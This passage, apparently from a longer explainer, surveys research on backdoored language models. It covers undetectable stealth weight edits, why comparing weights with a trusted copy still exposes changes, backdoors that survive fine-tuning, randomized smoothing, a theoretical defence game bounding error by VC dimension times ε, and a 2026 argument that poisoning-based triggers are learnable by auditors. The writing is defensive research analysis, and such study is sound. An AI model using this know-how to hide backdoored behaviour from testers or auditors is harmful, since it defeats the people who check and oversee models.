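*Stealth edits to large language models* (2024) reaches a related conclusion about direct changes to weights. It proves that a single metric determines how easily someone can edit a given model, and concludes that every family of modern language models is vulnerable to highly targeted, undetectable edits. An edit that affects one prompt is extremely hard to find by testing the model with other prompts, but it is not undetectable in every sense, because it still changes the weights stored in the model's file.

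### Why an exact copy still exposes the change

Despite these results, a defender can still compare the weights with an exact trusted copy. The proof for testers who see the weights concerns a different task, distinguishing an altered network from a freshly trained one. Two honest training runs that start from different random numbers also end with different weights, so a difference alone doesn't show tampering. The tester can only judge whether the weights look like the product of honest training.

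As an analogy, someone could use a secret rule to write a fake list of coin flips. If the rule were good enough, the list would look random, and nobody could tell from it alone that it was fake. But someone who had kept a record of the real flips could tell by comparing the two lists.

The bank has no such record because the dishonest company trained the only model. Someone who downloads a third-party variant of an open retriever has no such record either.

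The comparison has to use the models' files. The result about questions and answers applies even to a tester who can question both models, so running the same inputs through the suspect model and the trusted copy would not help detect a backdoor of that type. A customer who rents a hosted model and never sees its weights can only compare outputs.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore also look for remedies that don't depend on detection. One is to make the outside company prove that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because the backdoor they designed to hide from testers with full access changes only those numbers. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training, and it helps only when the customer knows exactly what training to ask for.

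A defender could also train the suspect model a little further in the hope of removing the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can fail completely, because for any neural network there is a slightly larger one that gives the same outputs and doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method.

More conventional backdoors can also survive fine-tuning on clean data. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned one of their altered retrievers for five passes over 27,500 clean examples. F1 on ordinary HotpotQA questions rose from 54.0 to 55.5, but on triggered questions it stayed at about 25.5. Removing the smallest 30% of the weights before fine-tuning gave almost the same result.

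A third remedy runs the model many times on the same input, with different random noise added each time, and averages the outputs. This weakens the effect of any small change made with the key. The user has to know roughly how large that change can be. Too much noise makes the answers to normal inputs worse, and an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare for it.

### Judging one question at a time

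A defender may not need to decide whether a model is altered if they can recognise the moment when the alteration takes effect. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker picks an original function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
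3. The attacker changes the function so that its answer to the trigger flips, while at most a share ε of all inputs get a different answer.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can see the whole function but has no copy of the original. The defence learns from the function's own answers to random inputs, predicts the answer to the input in question, and repeats this with new samples. The defender rejects the actual answer if most predictions disagree with it.

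With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of error is, up to a constant factor,

VC × ε

and it never has to exceed 50%. VC stands for the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible a family of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the family contains every possible pattern of answers. With a dimension of 10 and a change that affects one input in 100,000, the error is on the order of one in 10,000.

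In this game, a narrower change is easier to catch because the defender can better predict the correct answer when the attacker leaves more of the function intact. Random testing is more likely to miss a narrower change.

That works only if the other answers carry information about this one. Suppose a system stores 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts, all asked about equally often, and each could have had either answer. The dimension is 1,000, and changing one fact gives an ε of 1/1,000, so the product is 1 and the guarantee disappears. The defender can only guess at random whether the changed fact is right, because the 999 others provide no information about it. A shop's return period is a fact of this kind. A French actress's mother tongue is easier to check, since other things the model has learned about her make English an unlikely answer.

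Christiano and colleagues prove that defenders with realistic computing power have an efficient defence for any efficiently learnable family of functions. They also prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no such defence exists for the family of all polynomial-size circuits, a very broad class of programs. Neither result offers much practical reassurance about large neural networks, because these are so flexible. The game also favours the defender in one respect, because the trigger is random, whereas real attackers choose which facts to change. As before, a defender with the original function would win every time by comparing its output on the same input.

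### Backdoors learned from examples

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) is the most recent reply to the impossibility results. It concerns backdoors that an attacker installs only by labelling training examples, some with the trigger and some without. Khilar relied on this argument when discussing the limits of weight scanning.

Kaneko argues that an attacker cannot install such a backdoor with a trigger rule too hard for an auditor to learn, if the auditor knows the training procedure and has as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The procedure turns labelled examples into a model that applies the rule, so the auditor can run it too and recover the rule about as accurately as the backdoor follows it.

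Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters were consistent with this. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, the attack's success and the auditor's reconstruction improved together. When Kaneko made the trigger rule cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance level.

To learn the rule, though, the auditor needs a representative set of triggering inputs, which are hard to collect when the trigger is rare. Kaneko also states that reconstructing a rule is a different task from detecting that a model has a backdoor. The proof excludes changes written directly into the weights, such as those made by ROME or CAREAttack.
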